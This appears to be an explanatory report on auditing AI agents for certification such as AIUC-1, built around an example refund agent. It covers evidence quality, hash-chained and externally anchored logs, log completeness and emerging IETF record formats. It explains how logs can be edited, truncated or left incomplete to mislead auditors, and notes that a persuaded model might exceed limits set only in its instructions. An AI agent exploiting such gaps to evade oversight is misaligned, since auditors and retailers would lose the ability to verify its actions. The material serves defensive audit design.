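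AIUC's July filing gives a partial answer by proposing definitions of an agent and its operating envelope. Under the filing's definition, an agent must be able to select and carry out actions with some autonomy. The refund agent clearly qualifies, but a tool that only drafts a refund for an employee to send probably does not, because the employee takes the action. Common usage is looser. Fin, for instance, includes summarisation and image generation agents among the systems that AIUC-1 might cover.

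However, the proposals were for the Financial Stability Board's glossary, and the requirements and controls in AIUC-1's July release still use "AI agent" without defining it. AIUC's list of system parts is also advice to financial institutions, and AIUC says the boundary "may include" these parts depending on the use case. AIUC has its own method for scoping AIUC-1 audits, and the auditor takes part in the scoping, so the vendor does not draw the boundary entirely alone.

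A better definition would settle arguments about borderline products, but it would not stop a vendor from certifying its safest agent and leaving out its riskiest. A standard should not necessarily forbid this, since a company may have good reasons to begin with one product. It would be more useful to require every certificate to identify the agent, version, tools, data and limits that the auditor examined. AIUC recommended something similar to the Board, saying that an assurance record could identify the configuration and operating envelope in scope. Adding this requirement to AIUC-1 as a core control would answer most of Zeltser's objection.

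### Common failures

The easiest mistake is to certify one product and advertise the whole company as certified. UiPath named the company in the headline of its announcement, but the text listed Intelligent Extraction Processing, Agents and Autopilot among the products tested. Fieldguide called itself the first certified AI platform for audit and advisory work in its headline, but the text specified that its "Field Agents" had earned the certificate. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the accounting software company BlackLine called itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn a certificate.

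UiPath and Fieldguide named the products, so a careful reader could find them. The badge is harder to interpret. Fin notes that certification typically covers specific products and not the whole organisation, yet a certified company may put the badge in its website footer, which usually appears on every page, including pages for products that no auditor has examined.

Leaving the riskiest tool out of scope does more damage. A vendor might certify a version of its customer service agent that only looks up orders, then offer refund processing as an optional extra. The certificate would be accurate, but a retailer that switched on the extra would have little evidence about the function most likely to lose it money. Zeltser warns that vague wording such as "the agent" usually means the certificate won't cover what the customer uses. An auditor can catch an omission by comparing the tools in the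 scope statement with the permissions on the agent's account and with its tool-call records. If the account can issue refunds, the refund tool belongs in scope even if the vendor says nobody uses it.

Some settings are difficult for anyone outside the company to inspect. Levy and Berger built a prototype auditor, itself an AI system, and gave it six scenarios, including a missing document, a tool error and an agent with private settings. For the private settings, the correct response was to mark them "not externally verifiable", claim no verification and list the evidence needed to verify them. The auditor's decisions matched the expected findings in all six scenarios. Levy and Berger wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers, so the result shows the approach is feasible but gives little evidence of how often it would work on real agents.

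An AIUC-1 auditor can see the code, configuration and logs, but a buyer usually sees much less, partly for security reasons. Under B003, AIUC-1 has companies limit what they publish about system configurations, because attackers could use the details. The vendor can still give a buyer the full scope statement in confidence. For each item, the scope statement should show whether the auditor inspected it directly, relied on a supplier's statement or could not verify it. The auditor should be able to inspect the refund cap directly, but often can't do the same for the training of a model that the software company rents.

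## Proving that safeguards operate: policies, screenshots and system records

The auditor needs evidence for each safeguard in the agreed scope. To show that the refund agent cannot pay more than $200 on an order without approval, the software company could supply a written policy, a screenshot of a settings page or a settings file. It could also let auditors read the payment records, watch an engineer request a $250 refund, or make the request themselves. An audit file could list any of these under the same heading, but some are much stronger evidence than others.

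### Six kinds of evidence

The table runs from weakest to strongest for a safeguard that software enforces.

| Evidence | What it can prove | Who could fake it | When it goes stale | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | What the company intends | Anyone who can write a document | When practice departs from it | Whether anyone follows it |
| Screenshot | What one screen displayed at one moment | Anyone who can edit an image or briefly change a setting | At the next change to the setting | Other screens, other systems and the rest of the period |
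| Exported configuration | The full settings at the time of export | An engineer who edits the file or exports it from a test system | At the next release | Whether the running agent uses those settings |
| Record read directly from the system | What the system did over a period | Someone who controls the system or its logs | Slowly, for past events | Anything the system did not record |
| Live demonstration | That the control works in a case the auditor watches | A company that prepares the case in advance | At the next relevant change | Cases that nobody demonstrated |
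| Auditor's own re-performance | That the control works on inputs the auditor chose | A company that gives the auditor a different system from the one customers use | At the next relevant change | Past operation, and tricks the auditor didn't try |

A policy is weak evidence by itself, but the auditor can compare it with the system. If the refund policy sets a limit of $200 per order and the payment software applies a limit of $200 per refund, one of them is wrong, and the auditor could not tell that from the software alone.

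Screenshots are easy to fake, because a web browser's developer tools let anyone change the text on a page in about a minute. An honest screenshot can also mislead, for example if an engineer captures the test system instead of the live one by mistake. A screenshot is more useful if it shows the page's address, the account and the date, and if the auditor can ask to see the same page again on a call.

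An exported configuration is a file, so an auditor can search it and compare it with last month's version. Its main weakness is that another setting may override it. The file might set the cap at $200 while a temporary server setting, added for a holiday sale, raises it to $500. The auditor would need to see the settings the running agent has loaded.

An auditor can read records directly by using a read-only account, or by choosing a query and watching an engineer run it, so that fewer people handle the evidence first. The software company still controls its own logs, so records from a source with no stake in the audit are better still. If the agent's log contains 3,000 refunds and the payment company's ledger contains 3,012 from the same account, twelve refunds went out by a route that the log does not cover, and an auditor who checked only the log would have missed them.

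Direct access also lets an auditor check everything instead of a sample. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 refunds (1%) exceeded the limit. An auditor who picks 25 refunds at random has about a 78% chance of seeing none of the 30 (0.99^25 ≈ 0.78), and the chance is the same if the auditor reviews 25 screenshots, even if they are all genuine. A short script could compare all 3,000 refunds with the limit.

In a live demonstration, the company operates the control while the auditor watches. This works best when the auditor picks the case on the spot, because a company can rehearse a case it chooses itself. For some controls, a demonstration is better than re-performance. AIUC-1 lists the ability to freeze the system as an example of what a security breach plan should include. An auditor should not freeze a retailer's live agent alone, but the retailer's staff can do it at a quiet hour while the auditor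 times them.

Re-performance is the hardest evidence to fake, but it shows only whether a safeguard worked on the day of the test. If the software refuses a $250 refund on 10 September, the refund cap may still have failed in August, so a careful auditor would also want the payment records and the history of changes to the cap.

### What the Delve allegations were about

In March 2026, an anonymous customer of Delve, a company that sells compliance software, accused it of supplying evidence for work that nobody had done. Delve, which had gone through the startup programme Y Combinator and raised $32 million in July 2025, promised to get customers through audits such as SOC 2 in days. The customer wrote in *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) that the accusations drew on the experience of several clients and on audit reports leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet.

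According to deepdelver, Delve's platform offered each customer ready-made board meeting minutes and three security incidents to record as a simulation, along with the same ten default risks to adopt as a risk assessment. Customers could accept each with a click. One default policy stated that the company managed its staff's devices centrally, but the actual process was to take a screenshot of each laptop's firewall settings. Most of the "integrations", which customers expected to collect evidence from their systems automatically, were forms for uploading screenshots.

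The platform also supplied a public page listing each customer's security measures. deepdelver's company could publish this page, already filled in, before it had done any of the work. The page listed a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, and data recovery simulations, neither of which the company had done.

Most seriously, deepdelver alleges that Delve generated the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, that the audit reports were identical across clients, and that the audit firms simply signed them. deepdelver estimates that more than 99% of Delve's clients had used just two audit firms in the previous six months. Hundreds of companies may have received such reports.

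According to deepdelver, Delve denied the claims when clients asked about them and blamed competitors. After the leak, the company reportedly changed its main auditor for ISO 27001, an information security standard.

The most credible parts of the anonymous accusation describe what the author's own customer account contained, because any other customer could check them. The author also admits that their company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them, and people rarely invent details that reflect badly on themselves. The claims about what Delve and the auditors intended are harder to establish from the outside. Using a template is not fraudulent by itself, since many companies start with a standard policy and edit it to fit.

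If the allegations are accurate, they show how little protection the weaker kinds of evidence give. An auditor could have found the invented board meetings by asking a director when the board last met, and could have checked the hosting company's records for the entries that a real data recovery test would have left. Both checks require a source outside the platform that supplied the document. A buyer who held two suppliers' reports could also have compared them, since two companies should not have identical findings.

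### Restricting unsafe tool calls

Requirement D003 is a good example because it combines software limits, records and human judgement. Human approval is optional under AIUC-1, but the retailer promises it in its scope statement.

| Safeguard | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed tools | A policy that the agent uses only approved tools | The live configuration, the permissions on the agent's payment account, and a refused attempt to charge a card |
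| $200 limit per order | A screenshot of the settings page | The code that enforces the limit, its change history, a check of all refunds and the auditor's own attempts to exceed it |
| Tool-call records | A monthly chart of refund totals | Individual records that match the payment company's ledger |
| Human approval | A flowchart of the approval process | Approval records that match the payments, and a test in which nobody answers |

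The agent's software may offer the model only certain tools, and the payment system may give the agent's account only certain permissions. An auditor should check both. If the software has a fault, the account's permissions still prevent the agent from charging a card. The auditor can confirm this by using the agent's account to attempt a small charge on a test card.

As an example of validation, AIUC-1 suggests checking a tool call's parameters before the call runs. For a refund, these include the order number, the amount and the destination. To test this, an auditor could request a refund on another customer's order, or to a card other than the one used for the purchase. A list of approved tools would not stop either request, because the refund tool is on the list.

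The auditor should first find out where the $200 limit is set. If it appears only in the agent's instructions ("never refund more than $200"), it depends on the model following them, and a persuasive customer may get the model to exceed it. If it is set in the payment software, nothing the customer writes can change it. Screenshots of the instructions and the payment settings might both display "$200", so screenshots alone would not settle the question.

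The auditor can then request refunds of $200 and $201, and a second refund on an order that has already reached the limit. The change history should show whether anyone raised the limit during the period and who approved the increase.

The tool-call records have to contain enough detail to check the other safeguards. AERF (2026), an open format for signed records of what agents do, paraphrases AIUC-1's evidence list as of May 2026. In that paraphrase, each tool-call entry includes the server that provides the tool, the tool and its version, the inputs and the time. Without the inputs, an entry would show that the agent called the refund tool at 14:02, but not whether it asked for $20 or $2,000.

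The approval step is the easiest to document badly. A flowchart that sends every large refund to a supervisor is evidence only of how the step was designed. A stronger test is to request a $250 refund and have everyone ignore it, because according to the scope statement the agent will not pay if nobody responds. The auditor should also check how people approve refunds. If one employee approved 300 in an afternoon, most of them within two seconds, the approval records are genuine but the control does very little.

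An automated check from LatticeFlow, which makes tools for evaluating AI, could cover part of this. It scores 1 if every enabled tool requires human approval, other than tools the company has explicitly exempted, and 0 otherwise. The refund agent would probably score 0, because it pays small refunds without human approval. Exempting the refund tool would raise the score to 1, but the check would no longer cover the tool that moves the money. The check is quick and its result is hard to dispute, but an auditor needs to read the list of exemptions alongside the score.

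### From risk to residual risk

AIUC recommends that financial institutions be able to trace each risk through to the final decision. For one risk in the refund example, the chain might run as follows.

The risk is that a customer obtains more money than the agent is authorized to pay. The control is the $200 limit per order in the payment software. Before testing, the retailer and the tester agree that the control passes if no order receives more than $200 without a person's approval.

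The tester requests refunds of different sizes, and the software handles them all correctly. The tester then sends two $150 requests for the same order at almost the same moment, and the software pays both. For each request, the software checks how much it has already refunded on the order. Neither payment has been recorded yet, so it finds zero both times, and the customer receives $300.

This problem would be hard to find in the configuration, which correctly sets the limit at $200, and easy to miss in a list of refunds, where each $150 payment is under the limit. An auditor would have to add up the refunds on each order. When the retailer does this for the past six months, it finds four orders that received more than $200 without approval, so the control was failing in practice, though rarely.

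The software company changes the payment software to process refunds on an order one at a time. Until the new version is live, the retailer sends any second refund on an order to a person. AIUC suggests that the evidence include exceptions and their expiry dates, so the record should state when this arrangement ends. Otherwise, it could stay in place for months, or someone could remove it before the fix is live.

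The tester then sends 100 more pairs of simultaneous requests, and no order exceeds the limit. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because if the fault still occurred in 3% of attempts, the tester would have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 100 pairs. The auditor can reduce this uncertainty by reading the changed code to confirm that every refund passes through the new step.

A fraudster with several accounts could still claim up to $200 on each of many orders until the agent reached its daily maximum. The retailer might accept this risk if an alert goes out when new accounts receive more than ten refunds in a day. The final record should include the accepted loss, the alert and the name of the person who accepted them. Someone reading it a year later could then disagree with the decision without having to reconstruct it.

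### The April 2026 release of AIUC-1

Before April 2026, AIUC-1's evidence list included items that a company could satisfy with a screenshot. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (March 2026) quotes one item for A006, the requirement on leaks of personal data, as "screenshot of code implementing PII detection and filtering". Such a screenshot shows that the code exists, but an auditor cannot run it, search it or tell whether the live system uses it. The list also included stronger evidence, such as logs of out-of-scope attempts and their frequency for C004, the requirement on off-topic replies.

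AIUC published its next release on 15 April 2026. CraftedTrust, which sells evidence and monitoring for agents, reports in its explainer *AIUC-1 Q2 2026* that the release updated or added 14 requirements and 23 controls. Many of the changes concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools that other companies may run.

Two of the changes affect D003. The control on authorising and validating tool calls now applies more directly to tools that an agent reaches through MCP, and the control on logging now covers details of those tools. A general log entry such as "agent issued refund" is therefore less likely to be enough. A tool's version matters because its owner can change what the tool does without changing its name. If a payment company releases a version of its refund tool that no longer checks the order number, an auditor could use the version in each record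 to tell which refunds went through it.

The release also made monitoring of third-party access mandatory (E009) and added controls on agents' identities and permissions. CraftedTrust explains this emphasis by noting that tools and outside agents can now appear while a system is running. A questionnaire that a supplier completed in advance cannot cover connections the agent makes during operation.

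The changes CraftedTrust reports are mostly about what the evidence has to contain, which may matter more than the file format. It describes no general ban on screenshots, but a company would find it tedious to use them to prove the inputs, version and time of several thousand tool calls. AIUC's registry lists the exact evidence items.

The release came a few weeks after the Delve allegations, but CraftedTrust does not connect the two. The changes concern agents' connections and identities, which were not at issue in the Delve case.

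### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP is the US government programme that checks whether cloud services are secure enough for federal agencies to use. Under its traditional process, a provider describes in writing how it meets each of a long list of controls, often over hundreds of pages, and an assessor reviews the descriptions. The documents take a long time to write and start to go out of date once engineers change the system.

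In March 2025, FedRAMP announced an approach called 20x. It replaces much of the narrative with "key security indicators", which are short statements of outcomes that a provider should be able to demonstrate. FedRAMP expects providers to check as many of them as possible automatically and to supply the results in a form that software can read. For example, a traditional document might describe how the company encrypts stored data, while an automated check could list all storage in the hosting system and report any that is unencrypted.

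FedRAMP began with a pilot for services that handle low-risk data, issued the first authorisations under it in 2025, and then moved to services with moderate risk. The pilot showed that a government can approve services partly on this kind of evidence. But the number of authorisations does not measure security, and it will take longer to learn whether services that qualify this way have fewer breaches.

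The precedent fits some parts of agent certification better than others. A program can check whether storage is encrypted, and it can check the refund agent's permissions and limits in a similar way. An automated check of whether the agent treats an angry customer fairly would depend on someone's judgement about what counts as fair.

### When a document is the best evidence

Some controls require human decisions, such as how severe each of an agent's risks is (C001) or which laws apply to it (E012). Querying the refund agent's software would not show why the retailer decided that a wrongly refused refund was a serious harm, so the evidence has to be a record of the decision and, ideally, a conversation with the person who made it.

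The Cloud Security Alliance takes the same approach in its audit guidance for companies that use AI. Auditors examine the policies that govern independent assessments, check that the company keeps an up-to-date list of applicable standards and regulations, and confirm that a board committee or similar body oversees the work. The evidence for these checks is mostly documents, and it is hard to see what other kind could be used.

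An auditor can still distinguish good documents from bad ones. E004 requires a company to define which changes to its system need approval. One of AIUC's examples is a change that moves the agent's test scores by 10% in either direction. The auditor can get the list of releases from the system, find those that met the definition, and check that each has an approval dated before the release. If the approval for a release on 4 May was created on 20 August, the week before the audit, somebody probably wrote it for the auditor. Records of rejected changes are also reassuring, because an approver who has never rejected a change may not be reading the requests.

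Documents are a problem when a company uses them in place of a test it could have run. Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documentation alone can satisfy some safety and society requirements, and advises buyers to look at the testing behind them. The concern is strongest for the society area, which, unlike the safety area, has no quarterly tests by outside experts.

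Screenshots are also useful for some controls, and they remain common in ISO/IEC 42001 audits, which mostly concern an organisation's routines. A screenshot of a training reminder is adequate to show that staff received it, and building a connection to the email system would waste money. A small company with one agent may reasonably use screenshots for minor controls and focus its effort on more important ones, such as those on a payment tool.

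### Automated evidence can also be wrong

Aguardic, which sells automated controls, sorted the 49 requirements then active into 23 that software can enforce and 26 that need human work. It argues that evidence for the 23 accumulates as the software runs, so a company can export its rules and their history when the auditor asks. These records cover the whole period, which is an advantage over screenshots collected in the week before an audit.

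The count of 23 is somewhat generous, because it includes F001 and F002, on cyberattacks and weapons, although Aguardic also lists the model developer's documents for those two as work that people must do. More importantly, enforcing a rule automatically does not prove that the rule works. Suppose that the retailer's filter for off-topic requests blocks 40 attempts in a month and misses 60. The log is good evidence of the 40 but contains no trace of the 60, and a filter that recognised nothing would log no off-topic requests at all. The auditor needs to test the filter with known off-topic requests to find out what proportion it catches.

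Errors in automated collection also spread further than errors by people. An employee who takes a screenshot of the wrong system affects one audit, but a compliance platform that checks the test system instead of the live one could report passes for hundreds of customers every day. Such a fault may last a long time because people rarely investigate passes.

One remedy is to test the check itself by giving it something that should fail. AERF instructs auditors to run a small program on a genuine signed record, which should pass, and then on a copy with one character of a claim number changed, which should fail. Similarly, the refund agent's auditor could ask the software company to raise the limit to $300 on a copy of the system and see whether the automated check reports it.

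Even a check that works properly depends on accurate inputs. AERF states that its format does not protect against someone signing a false statement. If the refund software recorded every payment as $200 regardless of the amount, the signatures would be valid and the check would pass every record. Only a comparison with an outside source, such as the payment company's ledger or the customers' bank statements, would reveal the false amounts.

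## Recording what the agent did

The payment company's ledger shows that money left the retailer's account, but not why. Suppose the retailer notices in April that order 5103 received a $480 refund in March, above the $200 limit per order. The retailer needs the execution record to find out whether a person approved the refund and what the agent had read before requesting it. This record logs what the agent received, which tools it called, who approved the action and what resulted.

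### What a record of one action has to hold

AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board a list of what execution records should contain. The table applies that list to the $480 refund and compares it with the core ("should") and supplemental ("may") controls in E015, AIUC-1's logging requirement.

| Part of the record | For the $480 refund | Question it helps settle | Place in E015 |
|---|---|---|---|
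| Input | The customer's message and photo | What did the customer ask for? | "Should" |
| Retrieved material | The order record and the returns policy, with its version | Had someone changed what the agent read? | Not named |
| Tool call with arguments | Refund tool and version, order 5103, $480, original card | What exactly did the agent request? | "May" |
| Identity | The agent's account and its permissions at that moment | Which program acted, and with what authority? | "May", in part |
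| Policy decision | The result of the check against the $200 limit | Did the safeguard run? | Not named |
| Approval | The approver, the time, and the order and amount approved | Did a person agree to this payment? | "May" |
| Result | The payment company's reference number and status | Did the money move? | "Should" for outputs, "may" for tool results |

A gap in any row can keep the retailer from finding out what went wrong. If the approval entry contains a name and a time but no amount, the retailer can't tell whether an employee approved the $480 the agent paid or only $48. If the result of the limit check is missing, an investigator can't tell whether the check failed or never ran, and the two problems need different fixes.

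D003 partly fills the gap by making the logging of tool calls a core control. But neither D003 nor E015 mentions the retrieved material or the outcome of the limit check. The closest wording in E015 is "processing steps", which a developer could read broadly or narrowly.

An applicant's evidence for E015 can also be weak. *Log model activity*, myctrl.tools' April 2026 copy of the requirement, lists a screenshot as the typical evidence for both core controls, such as one of the logging code or the storage system's retention settings. The auditor could make a stronger check by picking ten refunds from the payment company's ledger and asking for the full record of each.

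### Articles 12 and 19 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), one purpose of these logs is to capture events that could indicate emerging risks or significant modifications. The logs also have to support monitoring by the provider after release and by the company using the system. The Act lists specific fields, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. The provider of a recruitment agent has to work out which fields to log from the general purposes.

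Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. E015 calls only for "appropriate" retention periods but is more detailed about what the logs should contain. Prediction Guard's *EU AI Act compliance audit log* points out that a company can't create six months of records after the fact.

Article 12 does not mention tampering, so a log that an engineer can silently edit could still satisfy its wording. AIUC-1 makes tamper-evident storage only a "may" control. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre went further in its August 2026 interim guidance on agents, which calls for tamper-proof logs, according to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*. Most technology can't meet that requirement, because the usual techniques make changes detectable but don't prevent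 them.

### How a hash chain works

An engineer who wanted to hide the $480 refund could change the amount to $180 in the log's database. In an ordinary log, nobody reading it later would notice the change. A hash chain is the most common way to expose an edit like this.

In a hash chain, each record's hash (its short code) depends on both the record and the hash before it. With H as the function that computes hashes:

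h(i) = H(h(i−1) followed by record i)

Real systems often use a function called SHA-256, which takes too much work to compute by hand. A much weaker function is enough to show the principle. It puts the previous code and the refund amount side by side to form one six-digit number, divides that number by 997 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from 000.

| Record | Refund | Number to divide by 997 | Code |
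|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 000040 | 040 |
| 2 | $125 | 040125 | 245 |
| 3 | $480 | 245480 | 218 |
| 4 | $60 | 218060 | 714 |
| 5 | $95 | 714095 | 243 |

If the engineer changes record 3 to $180, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 915 for that record, but the log contains 218. If the engineer also replaces 218 with 915, record 4 no longer matches, because 915060 leaves a remainder of 811 and the log contains 714. To hide the edit, the engineer has to recalculate every code from record 3 onwards.

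Someone who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain in a moment. The rebuilt chain has the codes 040, 245, 915, 811 and 534, and they all pass verification. A digital signature doesn't help if the software company holds the signing key, because the company can sign the rebuilt chain too.

Deleting records from the end is even easier. If the engineer removes records 3, 4 and 5, the codes 040 and 245 are still correct, and the log looks as if those records were never written.

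The remedy is an anchor, a copy of the latest code that someone outside the company holds. Suppose the software company emails the auditor each night with the number of records and the last code, here "5 records, 243". The rebuilt chain ends in 534 and the shortened one has only two records, so neither matches the email. The auditor can hold the anchor without seeing any customer's data. An anchor protects only the records that came before it, so an engineer who edits that day's records at 3 p.m. can still rebuild the chain before the email goes out at midnight.

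The toy function also produces the same code for a refund of $1 and a refund of $998, so a forger could swap them without breaking the chain. Nobody has found two different texts with the same SHA-256 code.

### Intact is not the same as complete

Suppose the payment company lists 1,000 refunds from the agent's account in March, but the agent's log contains only 988. Each of the 988 matches a payment, the hash chain verifies and every nightly anchor agrees, yet 12 refunds never entered the log. Perhaps the software sent them again after a timeout, through code that nobody had connected to the logging system. Hashes can't reveal the missing refunds, because they protect only the records that exist. Numbering the records doesn't help either, because the logging software numbers only what it logs, so the entries would run from 1 to 988 without a gap.

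A log is intact if nobody has altered it and complete if it leaves nothing out. Financial auditors already test for both. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that the auditing standard ISA 315 separates "occurrence", whether recorded events happened, from "completeness", whether the company recorded every event. An auditor should therefore match the agent's log and the ledger entry by entry, in both directions. If a log of 1,000 refunds omitted 12 real ones and included 12 invented ones, its total would still match the ledger's.

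In an experiment that Zhao cites, Dai and colleagues injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The test is small and reported in a preprint, but the result is what one would expect from the reasoning above.

### Which claims about an agent an auditor can check

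A software company might tell buyers that "a person approves every large refund". Zhao argued in an October 2026 paper that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would show whether it is true, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Zhao adapted the idea from ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard under which accountants ask, before accepting a job, whether suitable criteria exist and whether they can get the evidence.

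A checkable version of the claim might read: "Under version 4 of the refund policy, every refund in March that brought the total refunded on an order above $200 had an earlier approval for that order and amount." The auditor would check this against the retailer's approval queue, the payment company's ledger and the agent's log, which the software company's system writes. The auditor would then find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable, and if it is undecidable, has to name the missing record.

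Zhao sets three conditions for finding such a claim supported. The auditor needs evidence that covers every action and comes from a source outside the audited party, such as the ledger. Each approval has to be tied to the details that determine the action's effect, such as the order, amount and destination, and recorded by an independent system. The auditor also has to test whether the log is complete, even if its signatures and hash chain verify.

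#### What the proofs assume and show

Zhao proves, within a simple model, that an auditor cannot properly find a claim supported unless these conditions are met. In the model, the audited party writes its own log and may omit actions, but it never logs an action it didn't take. Independent parties accurately record whatever passes through their systems, and the audited party can't alter their records.

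Suppose an agent's log for March shows 988 refunds, with a person's approval for each one that needed it. The log would look the same if the agent had also sent $480 to a fraudster without approval and the log omitted that payment. An auditor who reads only the log can't know whether every refund that needed approval got it, so "supported" and "contradicted" could each be wrong, and the only safe answer is "undecidable". Hash chains, signatures and outside anchors don't change this, because they protect only what entered the log.

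The argument for approvals is similar. If only the agent's software records them, its log could look the same whether or not a person approved anything.

Disproving a claim takes much less evidence than proving it. Proving that the agent got approval for every refund that needed it requires evidence about all of those refunds, but one $480 refund in the ledger with no matching approval is enough to disprove it, provided the approval queue's log is complete for the period in which someone could have approved that refund.

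These proofs are short, and their conclusions follow almost directly from the assumption that a company can leave things out of its own log. They are useful in practice because they apply to any log format, however sophisticated its cryptography. Zhao acknowledges that they show what is necessary but not what is sufficient.

The independence of the other records is the assumption that most needs scrutiny. In Zhao's example, the firm that runs the agent also runs the systems that keep those records, but with different teams. Using separate teams would protect against a careless agent team, but a firm that set out to deceive its auditor could alter all the logs. The refund agent is in a better position because the payment company is a separate business.

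#### One claim, five states of evidence

Zhao's example is an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm says that "a person approves every external email". Zhao narrows this claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Under the firm's policy, a signed-in person must first approve a grant, which is a permission issued by a separate authorization server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash. Every external email passes through the mail gateway, which keeps its own log.

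In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and allows email to any domain. The auditor cannot decide whether the claim about March is true, because a configuration does not record what the agent sent.

State B adds the logs for one email. The authorization server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded delivery at 10:02:15 to the same recipient, with a matching attachment hash. This email complied with the policy, but the auditor would still have to match the logs for all the others.

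In state C, the agent's log records that someone clicked a confirmation in its chat window, and the gateway shows the email going to a press address, but the authorization server has no grant for it. If that server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the whole claim. Zhao notes that the person may well have wanted to send the email, but a click that the agent itself recorded is not the approval that the policy requires.

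In state D, the agent's log entry for an email names no grant. The firm lost the authorization server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. A grant may have existed, so the auditor can't report a violation and the verdict is undecidable. The lost log is a separate finding about the firm's record-keeping.

In state E, the agent's log is signed, hash-chained and valid, and it contains three emails, but the gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. If the account is shared, the auditor can't tell which of these happened, so the verdict on that email is undecidable. The refund agent has its own account, which avoids this problem as long as no employee can use it.

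Zhao built the case as a teaching example and didn't test the method on a real agent. Nobody yet knows how often auditors using it would reach the right verdict, or how long it would take them.

### What each mechanism can support

Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, a working paper from September, starts with technical mechanisms such as hashes and signatures, and sets out what each can support, what it depends on and what it leaves open. Zhao instead starts with a claim and looks for the records that would settle it.

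A hash supports the claim that a stored record still matches the original, as long as somebody kept the record. An outside anchor supports the claim that the record existed by a certain time, but not that the event happened when the record says it did. A signature identifies the key used to sign, which is evidence of who signed only if nobody else had access to the key. In the refund case, a signed and anchored approval for $480 would make it hard for the approver to deny the approval later, but it would not show that the approver had the authority to give it or had looked at the photo.

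Brömme also proposes a measure of coverage, C = M/N, where N is the number of events that the company's rules require it to record and M is the number of those events for which it has a valid record. If the payment company's ledger supplies N, the March figure is 988/1,000, or 98.8%. If the software company counted N from its own log, the figure would be 988/988, and the calculation would leave out the 12 missing refunds. Brömme warns against counting N this way, and adds that even a score of 100% doesn't prove that nothing happened outside the monitored systems.

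That last caveat matters more for some actions than for others. Money can leave the retailer only through a few payment channels, and each has a ledger, so an auditor can come close to a full count of refunds. Leaks of information are much harder to count. If the agent tells one customer another customer's address in a chat, no outside company has a list of such disclosures to compare with the log.

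Brömme lists events that a company should always record, including granted and rejected approvals and changes to important documents. Brömme also recommends keeping the people or systems that collect evidence separate from the agents they observe. An AI auditor's findings need the same scrutiny as any other record. Like Zhao's paper, Brömme's is conceptual and includes no test.

### Draft formats at the Internet Engineering Task Force

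Auditors could check logs more easily if every supplier used the same format. Several people have submitted formats for agent records to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. An individual draft is not an adopted standard, and each one carries a notice that it is inappropriate to cite it except as work in progress. A supplier that calls its logs "IETF-compliant" because they follow such a draft is overstating the draft's status.

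#### Signed records with an independent custodian

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) sets out the most complete arrangement for recording an agent's actions. SCITT is an IETF architecture in which companies register signed statements with an independent service. Under the draft, an agent's operator creates one record for every action with real consequences, such as moving money or accessing regulated data. The record includes the agent's identity and version, hashes of its input and output, and an entry for each tool call. Information about the agent's permissions is optional.

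The operator signs the record and sends it to an evidence custodian, who must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. The custodian checks that the record follows correctly from the last one and that the operator captured it no more than 300 seconds before submitting it. The custodian then adds the record to a store from which nobody can delete anything, and issues a signed receipt.

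The draft's hash chain is a fuller version of the one above:

chain hash = SHA-256(content hash, previous chain hash, time of the action, agent's identifier)

The formula uses a hash of the record's content instead of the content itself, so an auditor can check the order and timing of the refunds without seeing any customer's message.

An operator can't rebuild this chain unnoticed, because the custodian and anyone with an old receipt would have the original codes. Emirdag concedes that an operator and a custodian who collude could still fabricate or suppress records. But the draft is too optimistic in treating a missing sequence number as evidence of suppression even when someone has compromised the logging software. A gap appears if a record disappears after receiving its number, but the 12 unlogged refunds never received one. Emirdag's April 2026 version expired on 15 October.

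#### A portable bundle for one session

*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) describes a simpler approach, in which a company exports all the records of one agent session as a single file, along with a hash chain and a small program that checks it. The recipient can run the check offline without trusting an outside service, which would suit a retailer investigating one disputed refund.

The September version has a serious flaw for this purpose. Each entry's hash covers the tool's name, the time and the cost of the action, but leaves out the tool's inputs and outputs so that companies can redact or shorten them without breaking the chain. The refund amount is one of the inputs, so an engineer could change $480 to $180 and the file would still pass. Signatures are optional, and without one anybody could rebuild the chain from scratch. Stone acknowledges that the format can't show whether recorded events happened,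 and recommends running the logging process separately from the agent when the stakes are high.

#### Other drafts

Agent Audit Trail, another individual draft on the IETF site, includes a section on recording an action before it runs. For the refund agent, that would mean one entry when it requests the payment and another when it gets a result. If the software crashed in between, someone reading the log would see a request with no result and know to check the ledger.

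AIMS, a draft on agent identity, is one of two documents that are further along. It belongs to an IETF working group, which gives it more standing than an individual's submission, but it is not yet a finished standard. Zhao reports that it requires tamper-evident audit records, but that the seven minimum fields cover the action an agent requested and not details such as the recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum without showing where the $480 went.

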